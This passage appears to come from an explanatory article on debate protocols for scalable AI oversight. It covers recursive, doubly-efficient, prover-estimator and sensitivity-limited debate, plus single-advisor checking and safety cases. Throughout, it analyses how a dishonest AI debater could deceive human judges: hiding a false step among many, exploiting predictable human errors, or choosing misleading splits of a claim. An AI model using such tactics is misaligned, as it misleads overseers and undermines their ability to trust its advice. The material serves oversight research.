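But Alice can copy the judge's reasoning only if it is a known computation, and nobody can write out a person's judgement as one. The researchers leave open how the count changes when the judge is a person or a large language model, or when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask whether the count would be as low in debates between real models.

### A false step that nobody can find

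Limited computing power is a serious problem for recursive debate. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 to the square root of x, into ten intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters know that a false one exists, but neither knows which.

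Bob has to choose an interval, which Alice then divides into ten again. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance in each round of staying with the false claim. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number, so he catches Alice about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. If x were prime, the debate would look the same to the judge, with Bob disputing one interval after another and Alice turning out to be right at the end. The judge therefore learns almost nothing from Alice's victory.

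Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because he could say the same about any long, correct argument. In this example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the debate. The method has a more serious problem when the debaters have good grounds for doubting a claim but cannot give the judge a similar shortcut.

### Writing out the whole argument

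*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by limiting the arguments Alice may make. Its example is a model that drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and a person would have to read every line to be sure the contract was right. Under the paper's rules, Alice writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check individually. Bob looks for a wrong step, and a person judges only the step in dispute.

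"Doubly efficient" refers to the work done by both the debaters and the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps and S units of memory, an honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, which is hardly more than solving the problem takes. The judge needs a number proportional to S log T and asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The researchers extended the result to human judgements that vary randomly between occasions, and wrote out the main theorem for this case in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

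Alice's argument about x fails under these rules because she could never write out 10³⁰⁰ separate checks. The rules would allow a forty-step calculation about visas and flights if a person could check each step. Bob could then go through all forty steps to look for the error.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out everything in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their later paper that the coder making the software change would need documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism. A model that reaches good conclusions but cannot explain how would be unable to defend them.

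The researchers also assume that the debaters can predict how people would answer, from their original training or practice in debates. This keeps the human workload small during training, because only the judge consults real people. After training, no person takes part. The developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so the protection depends entirely on Bob continuing to look for flaws and report them.

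### Betting on where the error lies

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first circulated in 2025, still narrows the debate but no longer requires Bob to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, without making counter-arguments. Alice then picks one part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until a person answers the final question.

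Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob was. If she says that his probability p is too low, she gains 1 − p when the part is true and loses p when it is false. Suppose she has made ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, her expected reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also earns her nothing on average. Bob lost under the older rules if he could not find the flaw in Alice's argument, but now Alice gains nothing unless she can find a flaw in Bob's probabilities. In the rounds before the final question, the rules compare Bob's probability for each claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts, so he also loses if he contradicts himself in a way that Alice can predict.

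An honest Alice now has a harder task. Suppose that all ten claims are true, but Bob insists that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% probability of being true. He is certain that the conclusion is false, when it is true, but he is only ten percentage points off on each claim. If he can keep spreading his error this way every round, Alice can win almost nothing.

The researchers therefore require arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. Now suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning that claim requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. A lower ρ makes it harder for Bob to hide a large error about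 the conclusion in small errors about the parts.

If Alice knows the answers to all the parts and her splits are stable, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. If she answers only 60% of the questions correctly, some Bob can limit her to little more than 60% of that amount. The difference is small, but it gives Alice an incentive to answer correctly during training, and the developer can tell from her average reward whether training has worked.

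This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with lying on a few. It also assumes that training settles into an arrangement where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. To show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof adjusts his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

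An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

If Alice can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safe way to fail, because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A judge who follows it will accept less advice, both true and false.

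### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of stability more directly. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with probabilities set by the rules, and the debate continues with that part until a person judges the last part picked.

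Suppose Alice says 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim, and everyone has agreed to accept the majority view. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those 17. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have as little as a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses.

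If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that probability is 1/64, and running the debate 191 times raises it to 95%. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 parts at each level would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol limited to asking people questions and observing their answers can do much better for such an argument. In the example, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human answers, even with an honest Bob's help.

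These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This should make training more stable, since neither model has to keep adapting to the other.

Besides having limited sensitivity, an argument must take only a few levels to reach questions that a person can answer. If Alice argues that x is prime by repeatedly splitting the possible factors in half, each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But it would take about 1,000 rounds to reach a single number, and Bob would catch her about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ debates.

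Many valid arguments fail these tests. A mathematical proof is usually worthless if any step is wrong, so a forty-step proof has a sensitivity of 40. The competition mathematics in the 2026 training runs would therefore fit this protocol poorly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

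### Checking without an opponent

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob hardly needs to be a debater. He only has to calculate a sensitivity and draw at random, neither of which requires knowing which papers support the claim. In simple cases, an ordinary program could do both. This raises the question of when an opponent is necessary.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail. They cite a proof that no protocol with a single advisor can efficiently verify every computation that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every one of a thousand human answers, for example, the judge has to check them all. But they show that one advisor is enough if changing a small share ε of the human answers would not change the result. The judge can then check a random sample,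 and the number of human answers required is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the result, the judge needs on the order of a hundred answers.

An opponent's knowledge is therefore most valuable when one mistake can overturn the conclusion. A random check would probably miss the mistake, but an opponent who can find it will show it to the judge. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the opponent to do this. When an argument can survive many small mistakes, random checks can replace much of what the opponent does.

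All of these theorems define the correct answer as whatever the people consulted say. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, assume instead that people make mistakes. One model defends a fixed claim and a person checks details of their own choosing, so this resembles consultancy. But the person may accept the claim only after enough checks succeed, no matter how convincing the model sounds.

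In their example, an organiser is checking a conference schedule against J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the check passes with probability no greater than

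1 − c/J.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

The required number of checks can be impractical. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 successful checks, far more than the 20 that Zhang and colleagues allow in their example. A long review also makes true claims more likely to be rejected, because a single mistake by the organiser can cause a rejection. Even if the model always answers properly, the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes all 332 checks is 0.9³³², or less than one in 10¹⁵.

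Small checks are better than one large check only if they are much easier to do. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick randomised tests of the product. Under their assumptions about difficulty, the full calculation would let a false result through up to 6.2% of the time, above their 5% limit, and the five tests at most 3.3% of the time. Halving the assumed difficulty of the full calculation lowers its maximum to 3.4%, which also meets the limit.

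They have not tested the protocol on people. In their simulations, a second model questioned the first, but without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6's original answer in 101 of the 151 cases where it was right and 7 of the 47 where it was wrong, a discrimination of 0.52. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, a discrimination of −0.07. Questioning the advisor evidently helped little when the judge could not assess the replies.

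### Where persuasion can still get in

A person who answers one small question never hears a confident speech, but the advisors can still influence the verdict by how they divide the problem. In the Bali example, Alice might argue that the traveller cannot go because she has no passport, she leaves in three weeks, and an ordinary passport takes longer than that. All three claims are true, but the rule that combines them is wrong because an ordinary passport is not the only kind.

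Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check whether correct answers to the parts would settle the whole question. A judge who has never heard of the expedited service may not notice that the parts in this split don't, and the rules don't let Bob mention it. A designer could let Bob challenge the split, but the judge would then have to weigh the debaters' arguments against each other again. A badly chosen split can therefore mislead the judge through the same omission as in consultancy.

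The debaters may also influence which question reaches the judge. Bob chooses it in the original recursive debate, Alice chooses it in prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues select it at random. Suppose a true argument contains 1,000 small questions and the judge consistently gets ten of them wrong. If Bob can predict those ten, he can defeat the argument every time by choosing one of them, even though the judge is 99% accurate. If the question is selected at random, the argument loses only 1% of the time.

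Random selection gives less protection against a dishonest Alice. If she knows which false statements people tend to believe, she can build her argument so that its only false parts are of this kind. The judge will then approve a false part even if Bob picks it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee has a similar problem, because it requires the organiser to be reliable whatever the model says, including when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way.

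Under the theorems of debate, such a verdict is not a mistake, because human answers are correct by definition. An honest debater in these models is one who correctly reports what people would say. As with panels of judges, asking more people does not remove an error that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that future protocols need to address. They also mention that debaters could split a claim into parts that contain hidden information.

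### What a developer would have to defend

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to argue that the remaining errors were tolerable for a particular use. Engineers in safety-critical industries call such an argument, together with its supporting evidence, a safety case. Buhl and colleagues have sketched one for debate that would combine theoretical results with experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think prover-estimator debate contributes to the theoretical part, but say that many other gaps remain in the full case.

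The protocols above depend on at least four assumptions about people and the questions they receive, and the evidence for them is thin.

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People can reliably judge one small question in isolation | Unfavourable, from one set of experiments |
| Debaters cannot predict or exploit people's mistakes | Unfavourable for model judges; no direct test with debaters trained against people |
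| People notice when true parts do not establish the whole claim | No direct test in the studies discussed here |
| Important claims have arguments that survive a few mistakes | Plausible for claims based on many studies; unknown in general |

In experiments from 2020, as Zhang and colleagues summarise them, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some of the invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a serious difficulty for all of these protocols, because a short question can still be hard to answer in isolation. Someone who sees only one clause of a contract, for example, may not know how another clause defines its terms.

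The evidence that debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses comes from training runs in which model judges read whole solutions and critiques. It does not show whether judges who answer only narrower questions would have fewer weaknesses to exploit. To test this directly, researchers could train debaters under one of these protocols, then compare human judges' error rate on the questions that reach them through debate with their error rate on questions drawn at random from the same arguments. A higher error rate on the questions from the debates would suggest that the debaters had learned to steer toward questions that people tend to get wrong.

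Such a test would also need to be repeated. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they tend to justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies especially to debate, because an error rate measured before training shows how often people err on questions that the debaters have not yet learned to choose. That rate may be much too low once the debaters have practised.
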